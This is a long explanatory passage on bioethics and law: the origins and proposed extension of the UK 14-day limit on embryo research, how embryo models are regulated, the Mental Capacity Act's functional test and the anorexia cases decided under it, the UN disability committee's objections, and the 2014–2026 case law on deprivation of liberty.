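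In 1982 the British government set up a committee to advise on IVF and embryo research, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Nearly 300 organisations and specialists gave evidence, and the public sent another 695 letters and submissions. The committee's members disagreed about when a person begins and chose not to settle the question. In their 1984 report, quoted in Jackson's *Regulating embryo models in the UK* (2024), they called such questions "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements". They asked instead how it is right to treat an embryo, and concluded that it deserves some, but not absolute, protection in law. They recommended allowing licensed research on embryos up to a fixed age, beyond which no embryo should be kept alive in a laboratory.

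The Harvard committee on brain death had said little about the concept behind its criterion, but it did conclude that its patients were dead. Warnock's committee drew no conclusion about what an embryo is, before or after 14 days. People on both sides of the embryo debate objected that nobody can decide whether an embryo deserves protection without deciding whether it is a person. Cavaliere (2017) argues in *A 14-day limit for bioethics* that critics who wanted a consistent moral theory misunderstood the committee's job, which was to keep the public's trust and find rules that people with incompatible views could accept. Even so, three members of the committee refused to endorse its recommendations on research.

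### Why 14 days

An American government advisory board had already proposed a 14-day limit in 1979. Warnock's committee considered earlier limits, including day 5, when an embryo begins implanting in the womb, and day 11, when it finishes. Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee, argued for day 14 because the *primitive streak* appears at about that time. The streak is a line of cells that marks the start of gastrulation, when the embryo's cells sort themselves into the three layers that later form the organs.

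It also marks the last point at which an embryo can split into twins or merge with another. Before then, an embryo may still become two people or part of one, so it is hard to argue that it is already a particular person. McLaren said that if she had to name the stage at which she began being herself, it would be this one.

The committee's other biological reason was to rule out pain. According to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (Chan, 2018), the report put the start of neural development at around day 17 and subtracted a few days so that the embryo could not possibly feel anything.

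Warnock also wanted a limit that was easy to enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". An inspector can check a laboratory's records without examining an embryo or deciding what counts as a person. Warnock accepted that the exact number was arbitrary in a sense, but not that the committee had chosen it at random.

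Chan points out that these reasons offer some assurance that there is no single identifiable being to worry about before day 14, but they do not imply that such a being exists on day 15.

### The rule in law

In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban research on IVF embryos. The bill never became law, and five years later Parliament passed an act that closely followed Warnock's recommendations. *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015) attributes the reversal to scientists who campaigned together while their religious opponents split. Supporters of research had also begun to use the term "pre-embryo" for an embryo that had not yet developed the primitive streak, which made the limit sound like a biological fact.

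Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, no licence can authorise keeping or using an embryo "after the appearance of the primitive streak". The next subsection provides that the streak "is to be taken to have appeared" by the end of 14 days, counting from the day when the egg and sperm are mixed and leaving out any time in storage. Research must therefore stop on day 13 if the streak appears then, and must stop at the end of day 14 even if a microscope shows no streak. This legal fiction is stricter than the presumption in Indiana's early drink-driving law, which a driver could contest.

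In the terms Bernat, Culver and Gert used for death, the primitive streak is the criterion and the 14-day count is the main test. Parliament never supplied the concept, which would state what the streak is a sign of.

Cavaliere counts over a dozen countries with a version of the 14-day limit in statute. Appleby and Bredenoord (2018), in *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?*, name Canada, Australia, India, Japan and the Netherlands among those that adopted it in some form. In the United States, the limit took the form of guidelines.

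### Why it lasted

In 1990 no laboratory could keep a human embryo alive for more than about a week, and five or six days was usual. The 14-day limit therefore prohibited nothing that embryologists could do at the time, and for a quarter of a century none of them had to stop an experiment because of it. A blood alcohol limit, by contrast, makes some people change their behaviour on the day it comes into force, and they may complain to their representatives.

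The rule still reassured people who feared what scientists might do next, and it protected scientists from the threat of private prosecution. Warnock thought that both groups wanted legislation for these reasons. Chan similarly argues that having a limit backed by criminal penalties mattered more than where the limit fell. But because hardly anyone had a reason to challenge the rule, its long success is weak evidence that it could withstand pressure.

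That changed in 2016, when teams at the University of Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York reported growing embryos for 12 to 13 days. Both stopped before the limit. The law required the Cambridge team to do so, but *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* notes that the American team was following an international norm. The rule therefore influenced scientists even where breaking it was not a crime.

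### From 14 days to 28, and then 30

Researchers call the two weeks after day 14 the "black box". Gastrulation takes place and the first organs begin to form, but ultrasound cannot show an embryo this small. Tissue from miscarriages and terminations becomes available only from about day 28. A 28-day limit would therefore let scientists study a period they cannot study in any other way. Appleby and Bredenoord add that at 28 days an embryo has no functional neural connections or sensory systems, so it cannot feel pain.

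The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines influence laboratories worldwide, kept the 14-day limit in its 2016 edition but replaced it with case-by-case review in 2021. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) places that approach at one end of a range of options, with a new fixed limit at the other. The society cannot override national law, so the 14-day limit still applied to British scientists. In 2024 the chief executive of the British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), announced that it would recommend a new limit, which BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* gives as 28 days.

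The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, published the results of its own review on 8 December 2026 and found a strong case for extending the limit to a maximum of 30 days. Anyone who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a specific limit for their project, and the HFEA would make that limit an enforceable condition of the licence. Statute would therefore fix the maximum number of days, and the regulator would apply a standard to set each project's limit within it, which might be 18 days for some projects and 30 for others.

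The council explains the higher figure partly by what researchers could then study, including the closure of the *neural tube*, which develops into the brain and spinal cord. Failures at this stage cause conditions such as spina bifida, so the council treats it as a reason to continue research, even though the approach of neural development was a reason to stop in 1984. The two positions are compatible if the worry is about pain, since a tube of tissue without working connections feels nothing, but they are harder to reconcile if the worry is about destroying a developing human being.

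The review drew on a public dialogue with more than 200 people. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) reports that most participants wanted a fixed legal limit but differed on where it should be. They thought research must not continue past the point where an embryo can feel pain. The organisers did not ask them to vote on a policy. The limit remains 14 days, and only Parliament can change it.

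### Embryos made without fertilisation

While some laboratories were learning to keep embryos alive for longer, others were building stem-cell-based embryo models, which closely resemble embryos but are created without an egg or sperm. Researchers grow stem cells, often made by reprogramming skin cells, in conditions that make them organise themselves as an embryo's cells do. The simpler models reproduce only some parts of an embryo. *Integrated* models also contain the tissues that would form the placenta and other supporting structures, and might be able to develop further. Scientists like embryo models because they can make hundreds of thousands of nearly identical ones, while donated embryos are scarce.

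The 14-day rule fits these models badly. They don't begin with fertilization, so there is no day to start counting from. A model may also skip stages of natural development, so the primitive streak might appear out of order or not at all. In natural embryos, the streak appears and twinning stops being possible at around day 14, so a single time limit could stand in for both events, but engineers can build models in which they don't coincide.

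Whether the rule applies depends on how a country defines an embryo. The British definition, "embryo means a live human embryo", is circular. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that it covered embryos made without fertilisation by the cloning method that produced Dolly the sheep, because Parliament had intended the protection to be comprehensive. Jackson doubts that a court could do the same for embryo models. Nobody disputed in 2003 that a cloned embryo was an embryo, whereas most scientists think that models are not. The HFEA assumes that models fall outside the act, so British scientists need no licence to make them and face no statutory time limit, although a voluntary code has existed since 2024. According to Jackson, even placing a model in a woman's womb would not be illegal.

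A British minister could bring models under the act by regulation. But the act has no lighter rules for borderline cases, so every laboratory in the field would have to meet the full requirements for human embryos before continuing.

Australian law defines an embryo partly by what it can become. *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* quotes the definition, which includes an entity with a human genome that arises from any process of organised development, if it has the potential to reach the stage at which the primitive streak appears. In June 2020 researchers told the national licensing committee that they had made embryo-like structures from reprogrammed cells, and the committee immediately halted further experiments. It then decided that these "iBlastoids" were embryos. *Three-Dimensional Models of Implantation Using Human Stem Cells* describes the first licence,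 issued in October 2022, which allowed up to 117,010 models and required the work to stop before day 14 or at the first evidence of a streak. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics considers that this reading of the law has "effectively halted" such research in Australia. The licence shows that the work is allowed, but a delay of more than two years is a serious setback in such a fast-moving field.

The Dutch Embryo Act of 2002 covers cells with "the capacity to develop into a human being". This criterion seems closest to what many people care about, but nobody can confidently apply it to an embryo model. The only conclusive test would be to put the model in a womb, which would be dangerous and unethical. Chan describes a milder version of this problem, in which scientists can learn whether a structure has the potential to develop only by letting it develop past the point where the limit would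 require them to stop. *Beyond integration* records a Dutch classification that instead asks whether the researchers *aim* to mimic the development of an intact embryo. An official can check that aim against a research plan, but two identical models could fall into different classes if their researchers had different aims.

All three definitions work for an embryo from an IVF clinic, but embryo models showed that they define different things. One option is to regulate models by features such as the ability to feel pain, wherever those features appear. Chan objects that pain is a reason not to make something suffer, which rules on animal experiments already address, and few people would accept those rules as sufficient for human embryos. The Nuffield Council prefers to legislate that models are not embryos, ban implanting them, and let a regulator test further rules on a small scale. This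 would end the uncertainty for laboratories, but it would also treat two nearly indistinguishable things differently because of how scientists made them, which will be harder to defend as the models improve.

### Was the line arbitrary?

Scientists began asking for a longer limit at about the time they became able to reach the existing one. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, takes this timing to suggest that the rule may never have been a moral constraint, only a "pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept".

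Critics have called the 14-day rule arbitrary from the start. In the 1980s, critics on both sides said that an embryo of 13 days is morally no different from one of 15. Supporters of research concluded that only technical feasibility should limit it, and opponents concluded that there should be no research. But the same objection applies to any line drawn across a gradual process, including the 0.08% blood alcohol limit for drivers. It shows that the number could have been slightly different, which Warnock accepted.

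Chan thinks revision is compatible with the rule's purpose. She compares the limit to a fence that people can stand behind to examine the ground ahead before deciding whether to move the fence. She argues that a policy on a contested subject should be open to change, and that a limit that can move will not necessarily keep moving.

How well this defence works depends on which of the original reasons for the limit is at issue. The argument from pain is compatible with an extension, because the committee left a wide margin and embryologists now know more about when sensation becomes possible. The argument from twinning is not, because an embryo is already one individual at 15 days and remains one at 30. Anyone who accepted the 1990 compromise because no individual yet existed would have to abandon that reason to support an extension. Appleby and Bredenoord reply that a research embryo will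 never become a person, so destroying it later is no worse. That is a fair argument, but it applies equally at 60 days, so it does not justify setting the new limit at 28 or 30 days in particular.

Cavaliere therefore argues that feasibility and expected benefits are not enough to justify a change. She thinks the limit is valuable because it is a compromise, and that any revision has to respect the people who disagree with the research as well as those who hope to gain from it. The Nuffield Council's long public dialogue partly meets this demand. It also supports Warnock's belief that people care more about having a limit than about the exact number of days. Smajdor replies that the participants learned about the benefits from scientists, who stand to gain most directly, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. The council itself had found little reason in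 2017 to expect rapid progress from culturing embryos for longer.

One proposed extension in 36 years is weak evidence of a slippery slope. A better test will come if Parliament agrees to 30 days and a laboratory then learns to keep embryos alive for 40. If scientists then ask for a 40-day limit mainly because they can keep embryos alive that long, Smajdor's reading will be hard to reject.

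## Mental capacity: a four-part test for who may decide

Adults may normally refuse medical treatment, such as an operation, even if refusing will kill them. Doctors therefore need to know whether a refusal is the patient's own decision or whether dementia, delirium or some other condition has left the patient unable to make one.

*Legal capacity* is the ability to hold rights and duties and to exercise them. The law may let someone hold a right without letting them exercise it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) gives the example of laws that let disabled people own property but do not always recognise their sales and purchases. *Mental capacity* is a person's skill at making decisions, which differs between people and can change with circumstances. The committee found that most of the countries it had examined tie legal capacity to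 mental capacity, so a person who seems to lack the skill to make a decision loses the legal power to make it.

### Diagnosis, outcome or ability

In *A Local Authority v JB*, the UK Supreme Court described three ways of judging capacity. Under the *status* approach, people lack capacity because they belong to a category, such as people under 18 or people with a particular diagnosis. This is a rule in Kaplow's sense. It is easy to apply and two assessors will rarely disagree, but it is over-inclusive, because many people with schizophrenia or early dementia can make most of their own decisions.

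Under the *outcome* approach, the assessor looks at the choice itself and deems the patient incompetent if it defies conventional wisdom. Patients would then be free to decide only if they agreed with their doctors.

Under the *functional* approach, capacity depends on whether the person can make a particular decision and how they reach it. English law adopted this approach for medical treatment in a 1994 case, *Re C*. *Taking capacity seriously* (Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues, 2019) treats the case as an important influence on the later statute. C was a psychiatric patient with schizophrenia and a gangrenous leg. He refused an amputation and asked the court to stop the hospital from operating without his consent. He would have failed a test based on status, and probably one based on outcome. The judge asked whether C could take in and retain the information about the treatment, believe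 it, and weigh it to reach a choice. He found that C could do this, "in his own way", despite his illness.

### The Mental Capacity Act step by step

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* made the functional approach law in England and Wales. It presumes that a person has capacity unless someone proves otherwise on the balance of probabilities, meaning that incapacity is more likely than not. Before treating a person as unable to decide, others must take all practicable steps to help them do so, for example by explaining the choice in simple language or with pictures. An unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity.

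The assessor then identifies the decision, because a person may be able to make one decision and not another. How the decision is defined can determine the result, even when the person's abilities stay the same. JB, an autistic man, wanted to have sex with women, and psychologists thought he might assault them. The trial judge treated the decision as whether to *consent* to sex, and held that JB did not need to understand that the woman must consent too. The Court of Appeal, and later the Supreme Court, treated it as whether to *engage in* sex, so he had to understand that she must consent.

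Next, the assessor asks whether the person can do four things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each option
- retain that information, if only for a short time
- use or weigh it as part of making the decision
- communicate the decision by any means.

A person who lacks even one of these abilities is unable to make the decision. In the terms used for brain death, the abilities are part of the criterion, and the test is the interview in which a doctor or social worker checks them.

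Parliament left belief out of its test, though the judge in *Re C* had included it. This mattered in the case of a patient who did not believe her doctors' prognosis. According to ICLR, which publishes English law reports, the trial judge treated her disbelief as decisive. The Court of Appeal allowed her parents' appeal for that reason in 2024, after her death. Disbelief can show that a patient is unable to understand or weigh the facts, but it doesn't always.

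Finally, the *cause* of the inability must be an impairment or disturbance of the person's mind or brain. This covers temporary states such as unconsciousness after an accident and does not require a psychiatric diagnosis. The Law Commission, the public body that reviews English law, found the arguments for and against requiring an impairment or disturbance closely balanced. It kept the requirement so that the law would not apply to large numbers of people who merely make odd choices.

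The order of the two questions matters. The official code of practice told assessors to look for an impairment first, but in 2013 the Court of Appeal ruled that this was backwards. Judges still get it wrong, and ICLR's *(2025) WLR(D) 96* (2025) reports a successful appeal against one who had merged the questions. His reasoning was circular and risked the conclusion that everyone with a mental impairment lacks capacity. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2025), a bulletin by barristers who specialise in these cases, gives the correct order, in which the court considers the cause only after finding that the person cannot make the decision.

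If the person lacks capacity, somebody else decides in the person's best interests, and has to consider the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. (The resulting care can amount to confinement, a question that the UK Supreme Court (2026) considered in June.)

### Refusing food

In 2012 the Court of Protection, a specialist court that the act created, heard the case of E, a woman with severe anorexia. 39 Essex Chambers' *A Local Authority v E & Others* summarises the judgment. E saw her life as pointless and wanted to be allowed to refuse food. She did not seek death, but she knew that she would die. She could understand the relevant information, retain it and communicate her decision. The judge held that she could not weigh the information, because her obsessive fear of gaining weight had become "the card that trumps all others". Her anorexia was clearly the cause, so she lacked capacity,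 and the judge authorised feeding her by force.

It is difficult to say exactly what E was unable to do. She gave one consideration more importance than everything else, including her life. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion gives a religious commandment the same importance, and English doctors have to respect that refusal. E's priority, unlike the Witness's, came from an illness, but the act makes the illness relevant only after the assessor has found that the person cannot decide. An assessor who calls a priority an inability because it comes from an illness makes the circular argument that the 2025 appeal rejected.

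Courts have looked for better evidence. 39 Essex Chambers' *The NHS Trust v L & Others* describes another woman with anorexia, whom the court found unable to decide about feeding but able to decide about antibiotics and pain relief, which contain no calories. This shows that the court was not judging her by her diagnosis alone, but not that she was unable to decide about food, since the Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood will also accept antibiotics.

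The case of Ms X is more helpful. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Table of Anorexia Cases* (2024), two doctors thought that she lacked capacity to decide about her anorexia but not about her heavy drinking, although the drinking was also dangerous. Her drinking rose and fell with what was happening in her life, so she seemed to be choosing. An assessor can look for this responsiveness without deciding whether the choice is good.

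A conflict with the patient's own aims is also evidence. Patricia, as the courts call her, has had anorexia since she was about ten. *Patricia's Father & Ors v Patricia* (Court of Protection, 2025) records that she weighed about 19 kilograms when the case began, at 25, and that she repeatedly said she wanted to live. A psychiatrist had told the court in 2023 that the anorexia controlled part of her mind and stopped her from acting on what she knew was in her best interests. Anyone can see that refusing the food she needs to survive conflicts with wanting to live, whatever they think of either wish. This argument was weaker in E's case because E had accepted that she would die.

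Patricia's history also shows how much a finding of incapacity leaves undecided. In 2023 a judge found reason to believe that she could not decide about her treatment, but followed her wishes anyway and declared that force-feeding was not in her best interests. Another judge lifted that order in 2025 because the approach had failed and she was close to death. In the Court of Protection's *Re Patricia (MHA 1983 and s28 MCA 2005)* (2026), Patricia argued that she did have capacity. Since 1 July her hospital had fed her entirely by tube, twice a day, under restraint and sedation. The judge again found reason to believe that she lacked capacity. But the hospital had detained her under the Mental Health Act 1983, which allows clinicians to treat a detained patient's mental disorder without consent whether or not she has capacity. Passing the functional test therefore does not secure such patients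 the right to refuse that treatment.

### "Use or weigh"

Ruck Keene and colleagues examined 40 published capacity disputes from the Court of Protection's first ten years. The judges found capacity in 13 cases, incapacity in 22, and a mixture in five. When they found incapacity and named the missing ability, they cited the inability to use or weigh information in all but two cases.

To find out what judges mean by this, Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2021), in *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, coded the reasons in 131 judgments into nine kinds. The most common was the ability to *appreciate* information, which means applying it to oneself. A patient who can recite the symptoms of schizophrenia but denies having it may fail on this ground. The act's drafters left out the word "appreciation" because they expected it to cause complications, but judges evidently needed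 the idea. In 42% of the coded passages, judges did not tie the reason to any of the four statutory abilities.

One of the nine kinds is the ability "to value or care", where an assessor's own values can most easily enter the assessment. Kane and colleagues illustrate it with the judge's remark about E's trump card and a quotation from a case in which the patient acknowledged her prognosis and chose "to give it no weight". The judge in that case accepted her choice as an expression of her own values and outlook. Both patients dismissed a consideration that most people would find overwhelming. The judges may have been right to treat them differently, but the words "use or weigh" do not explain why.

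Judges know about this danger. 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* quotes a 2015 judgment, which warned that judging a refusal of life-saving treatment on its merits would penalise individuality and demand conformity. The act's protection for unwise decisions has the same purpose. But an assessor who thinks a choice is terrible has a strong reason to look for a defect in the reasoning behind it, and the act gives little guidance on what counts as a defect.

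Kim, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Broad concepts and messy realities*, propose using "understand" narrowly and separating the different reasons now grouped under "use or weigh". This would make an assessor's reasoning easier to challenge, but somebody would still have to make a value judgement about when a patient's priorities amount to an inability.

### Do assessors agree?

Researchers have tried to improve reliability with structured interviews. The most widely used is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). The interviewer tells patients about their disorder and the proposed treatment, then rates how well they understand the information, appreciate that it applies to them, reason about it and express a choice. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* describes it as a way for clinicians to obtain and organise information, so it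 supports a judgement about capacity rather than replacing it.

Trained raters can agree very closely. In *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*, psychiatrists used two MacArthur instruments with patients whom criminal courts had detained in a secure hospital. They reached a kappa above 0.946, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* also reports good reliability, in a small sample of psychiatric inpatients.

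These results are weaker evidence about ordinary practice than they appear. The secure-hospital psychiatrists interviewed patients jointly, so they rated the same answers. Two assessors who meet a patient on different days and explain the treatment differently could easily agree less. The researchers also excluded patients with dementia, delirium or a moderate or severe learning disability, whereas 70% of the people in Ruck Keene and colleagues' court cases had dementia or a learning disability. In 15 of those 40 cases the experts or professionals disagreed with each other, and in four more the judge disagreed with all of them. These cases reached court because someone disputed the person's capacity, so the figures overstate disagreement in general, but they show that expertise does not settle the difficult cases.

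The validity of the MacCAT-T is a separate problem. It measures appreciation, which is not in the English statute, and some critics think it neglects emotions and values. The law firm Hill Dickinson's article *Anorexia nervosa and capacity* describes an intelligent woman, called Beatrice in court, who fully appreciated that she would die if she kept eating 260 calories a day. The court still found that she could not decide about nutrition. Interviewers might all give her high scores for understanding and appreciation and still miss the reason for the court's finding.

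Incapacity is common in hospitals, and staff often miss it. *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* (2011) reviewed 43 prospective studies of capacity instruments in adult medical patients without severe mental illness. *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity* repeats the usual figures that 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity and that clinicians recognised the incapacity in only 42% of those patients.

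*Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients* reports a similar prevalence from a university hospital, where researchers assessed patients within 72 hours of admission. Of these, 52 (26.7%) lacked capacity. This was obvious in 38 because they were unconscious or severely confused, but identifying the other 14 required a psychiatrist. The researchers excluded 70 patients who were too unstable, did not speak French or refused to take part, so the true share may differ.

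The British act does not seem to have solved the problem. In *Overestimating patients' capacity*, senior nurses judged that 21% of medical patients and 6% of surgical patients lacked capacity, well below the proportions in earlier research that used stricter criteria. One likely reason is that staff question capacity mainly when a patient refuses something, so a confused patient who agrees to an operation is not assessed. The act rejects judging capacity by the outcome of the patient's decision, but that outcome may still determine which patients are assessed.

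Psychiatric patients have capacity more often than the status approach assumes. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* cites a systematic review of 37 studies in which a median of 29% of patients lacked capacity to decide about treatment, though the studies varied widely. Hospital records are harder to interpret because they cover only the patients whom clinicians chose to assess. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, based on the records of more than 17,000 inpatients in South London, reports that the share of assessed patients found to lack capacity fell significantly during the study period. One possible reason is that before the act, clinicians mostly assessed patients who obviously lacked capacity, and later they assessed patients more routinely. *Managing Dual Diagnosis Patients and the Importance of Assessing Capacity* reports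 that records from another London service showed an assessment in only 34.9% of 696 acute admissions.

### The UN committee's objection

Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities states that disabled people enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The committee that monitors the convention concluded in its 2014 comment that this rules out all three approaches, including the functional one. It objects first that states apply functional tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way. It also objects that states use such a test as if it could accurately measure "the inner-workings of the human mind", and then take away a basic right from anyone who fails.

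The committee holds that even a perfectly accurate test would not justify taking away legal capacity, because all people have it by being human. It says states must abolish *substitute decision-making*, in which someone else can decide for a person against their will and in their supposed best interests, even when it covers only one decision. If others cannot find out what a person wants after significant efforts, they should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences.

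The evidence on reliability gives the committee's doubts some support. The charge of discrimination is harder to assess. JB's lawyers relied on Article 12, and in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021) the UK Supreme Court answered that the act sets no separate standard for disabled people. The court added that it would not examine whether Britain had breached a treaty that Parliament had not made part of domestic law. Its first answer is incomplete. If a brain injury leaves one person unable to weigh a decision and infatuation leaves another equally unable, only the person with the brain injury can lose the right to decide. Yet removing the impairment requirement would let courts take over the infatuated person's decision as well, which the Law Commission wanted to prevent.

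Some governments had anticipated the dispute. When Australia ratified the convention in 2008, it declared that it understood the convention to allow substitute decisions as a last resort and with safeguards. Canada, which ratified in 2010, reserved the right to keep using them.

Ruck Keene and colleagues find parts of the committee's challenge more convincing than others. They reply that a properly applied functional test need not deny anyone's rights. In their view, the test identifies when people cannot make their own decisions, and whether the law treats those people equally depends on how it responds to that finding. Kane and colleagues add that critics who would abandon mental capacity have not offered a replacement that serves all of its ethical, legal and social purposes.

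Patricia's case is difficult for both sides. The functional test lets others overrule a woman who says clearly and consistently that tube-feeding is torture. But under an instruction to follow her will and preferences, somebody would still have to decide which of her wishes counts for more, because she wants to live and also wants to refuse the treatment that her doctors think will keep her alive.

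### Supported decision-making

The committee wants states to replace substitute decisions with supported ones. A disabled person might choose trusted people to explain the options, use a sign language interpreter at the bank, or write down in advance what should happen in a crisis. The person still makes the decision. The committee accepts that supporters may manipulate the people they help, so it requires safeguards against undue influence.

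The British act already requires that a person be given practicable help before anyone finds them incapable, but Ruck Keene and colleagues found that judges considered this duty in only 23 of their 40 cases. Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 went further and replaced guardianship for disabled adults with support. Judges there can still appoint a supporter for someone who cannot express any wishes, so they need a way to recognise such a person. This is a much narrower question than whether someone can weigh information.

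Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, which came into force in April 2023, is a compromise. It lets people appoint an assistant or make decisions jointly with someone they trust. It keeps the four abilities from the British act but drops the link to an impairment of mind or brain. This change addresses the complaint that the law singles out disabled people, but not the committee's objection to testing mental capacity at all.

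The committee has not softened its position. The International Disability Alliance's *Article 12 CRPD* (2025), a collection of the committee's recommendations, shows that in 2025 the committee relied on the 2014 comment to criticise North Korea, where the law requires some disabled people to act through parents or guardians. In England and Wales, the judge in Patricia's 2026 case still began by asking whether she had the capacity to decide.

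## The "acid test" for deprivation of liberty, 2014 to 2026

People who fail the functional test of capacity may have to live where others think best, for example in a care home with a locked front door. If this amounts to a *deprivation of liberty*, Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights applies. It allows a state to deprive people of their liberty only in listed circumstances and by a procedure laid down in law, and it lets anyone detained ask a court to decide quickly whether the detention is lawful. Article 5 does not cover milder restrictions on movement.

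In England and Wales, a care home or hospital that deprives someone of liberty has to apply for authorisation under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. Two independent assessors then examine the case, and the person gets a representative and a way to challenge the arrangement in the Court of Protection (Walker, 2026, *Rule of law*). The Mental Capacity Act defines deprivation of liberty by reference to Article 5, so judges who interpret that article also decide how many people get the safeguards (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026, *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*).

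Parliament created the safeguards because of the case of HL, an autistic man who could not speak. He went into a psychiatric hospital in 1997 without resisting and never tried to leave, but staff would have stopped him if he had tried. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the hospital had deprived him of his liberty without a proper legal procedure.

### Three people and one test

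The UK Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Cheshire West* concerned three people with learning disabilities who lacked capacity to decide where to live. MIG lived in an ordinary family home with a carer. Her sister MEG lived in a small NHS residential home, where she took tranquillisers and staff occasionally restrained her. P lived in a shared house with staff support. The Court of Appeal had held that none of them was deprived of liberty.

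11KBW's *Joanne Clement KC and Zoe Gannon successful in the Supreme Court* (2026) sets out the three elements of a deprivation of liberty in Strasbourg's case law: the person is confined to a restricted space for a material time (the objective element), they have not validly consented (the subjective element), and the state is responsible. For the objective element, the majority adopted what Lady Hale called an acid test, under which a person was confined if they were under continuous supervision and control and were not free to leave. For the subjective element, the court assumed that someone without capacity to decide about their care could not consent to it. All three people were therefore deprived of their liberty, however content they were or homely their placement.

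Lady Hale's practical reason for a simple test was that it would spare officials and courts a "minute examination" of the living arrangements of every person in this position. Her moral reason was equality. Chester Nub News' *Implications for UK's social care sector as Supreme Court overturns Cheshire West* quotes her best-known line, "A gilded cage is still a cage", and reports her insistence that human rights do not belong only to people who can look after themselves. The majority also wanted someone independent to check regularly that each placement still suited the person, and thought only a finding of deprivation would guarantee this.

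Three of the seven justices, Lords Carnwath, Hodge and Clarke, agreed with the majority about P but dissented about the sisters. They found no universal test in the Strasbourg cases and preferred to look at each person's situation. Lords Carnwath and Hodge said that nobody using ordinary language would describe people living happily in a family home as deprived of their liberty.

### A queue of more than 100,000

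England had about 13,000 applications in 2013–14 and roughly ten times as many the following year. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England, 2024 to 2025* (2026) shows that the number kept rising, from 195,840 in 2015–16 to 364,900 in 2024–25. Local authorities, which process the applications, never caught up, and 118,850 were still outstanding at the end of 2024–25.

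The legal time limit for a standard application is 21 days, and local authorities met it in 21.1% of cases. Completed applications took 126 days on average. More than half of the year's applications came with an urgent authorisation, which a home or hospital issues to itself for up to a week initially. Someone could therefore spend months in a placement without approval from anyone outside it.

Local authorities completed 353,935 applications that year, 178,140 of them (50.3%) without any assessment. Many of the people concerned had probably died, gone home or moved before an assessor reached them, since hospital stays are usually much shorter than the wait for an assessment. When assessors carried out a full assessment, they approved the arrangement 97.5% of the time.

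11KBW, the chambers of the government's barristers in the later Supreme Court case, says that about 400,000 people a year in England and Wales were treated as deprived of liberty under the test. *Three members of chambers appear in a landmark Supreme Court decision* (2026), from 39 Essex Chambers, whose barristers were on the other side, gives the same figure. It is close to the number of applications. Healthcare Inspectorate Wales reports rises of 1,165 applications (10%) to local authorities and 1,739 (23%) to health boards, which implies a Welsh total of about 22,000. Adding England's applications brings the total to about 387,000.

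But one person can be the subject of several applications in a year, for instance after moving from a hospital to a care home. In England, officials granted only 155,690 applications. 400,000 is therefore a reasonable estimate of the caseload, and it allows for some people outside care homes and hospitals, whose placements need a court's approval. It greatly overstates the number of people an assessor had found to be deprived of liberty.

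### Why the court overruled itself

The challenge came from Northern Ireland, whose health minister wanted to revise the code of practice so that people who lacked capacity could still consent to their confinement by showing that they were content with it. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the Supreme Court whether this would breach Article 5. She saw no need to reopen the acid test, but the UK health secretary intervened to argue that the test was wrong. The charities Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society objected that the court had no actual person's circumstances to consider.

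On 2 June 2026 seven justices of the UK Supreme Court, including Lord Hodge, unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) identifies six errors in the earlier majority's reasoning. The acid test treated two relevant facts as sufficient, whereas the Strasbourg court looks at the whole situation. It left out whether the person objected, how normal the setting was, and what the restrictions were for. It also did not account for people whose own condition, rather than any outside force, keeps them where they are. Finally, the majority equated a lack of legal capacity with a lack of valid consent.

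The Supreme Court rarely departs from its own precedents, and a disagreement about old cases was not enough reason to do so. Kelly and colleagues report that it also cited practical difficulties, "unjust costs" and a problem with appeals. A resident who thinks British judges have defined deprivation of liberty too narrowly can complain to Strasbourg, but a local authority that thinks the definition is too broad cannot, because public authorities have no right of appeal there. This meant that only the Supreme Court could correct the 2014 test if it was too generous.

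In its place, the court restored the approach of a 1980 Strasbourg case, *Guzzardi v Italy*. An assessor starts with the person's actual situation and considers the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how staff carry them out. No single factor is decisive. Deprivation differs from restriction only in degree, and in difficult cases the assessor asks how close the situation is to confinement in a prison cell. On this view, locking a care home's doors to stop confused residents from wandering into the street is a fairly limited measure. For someone who lives in their own home as they wish, the restrictions would have to be much more severe to amount to deprivation, such as restraint, medication and seclusion combined.

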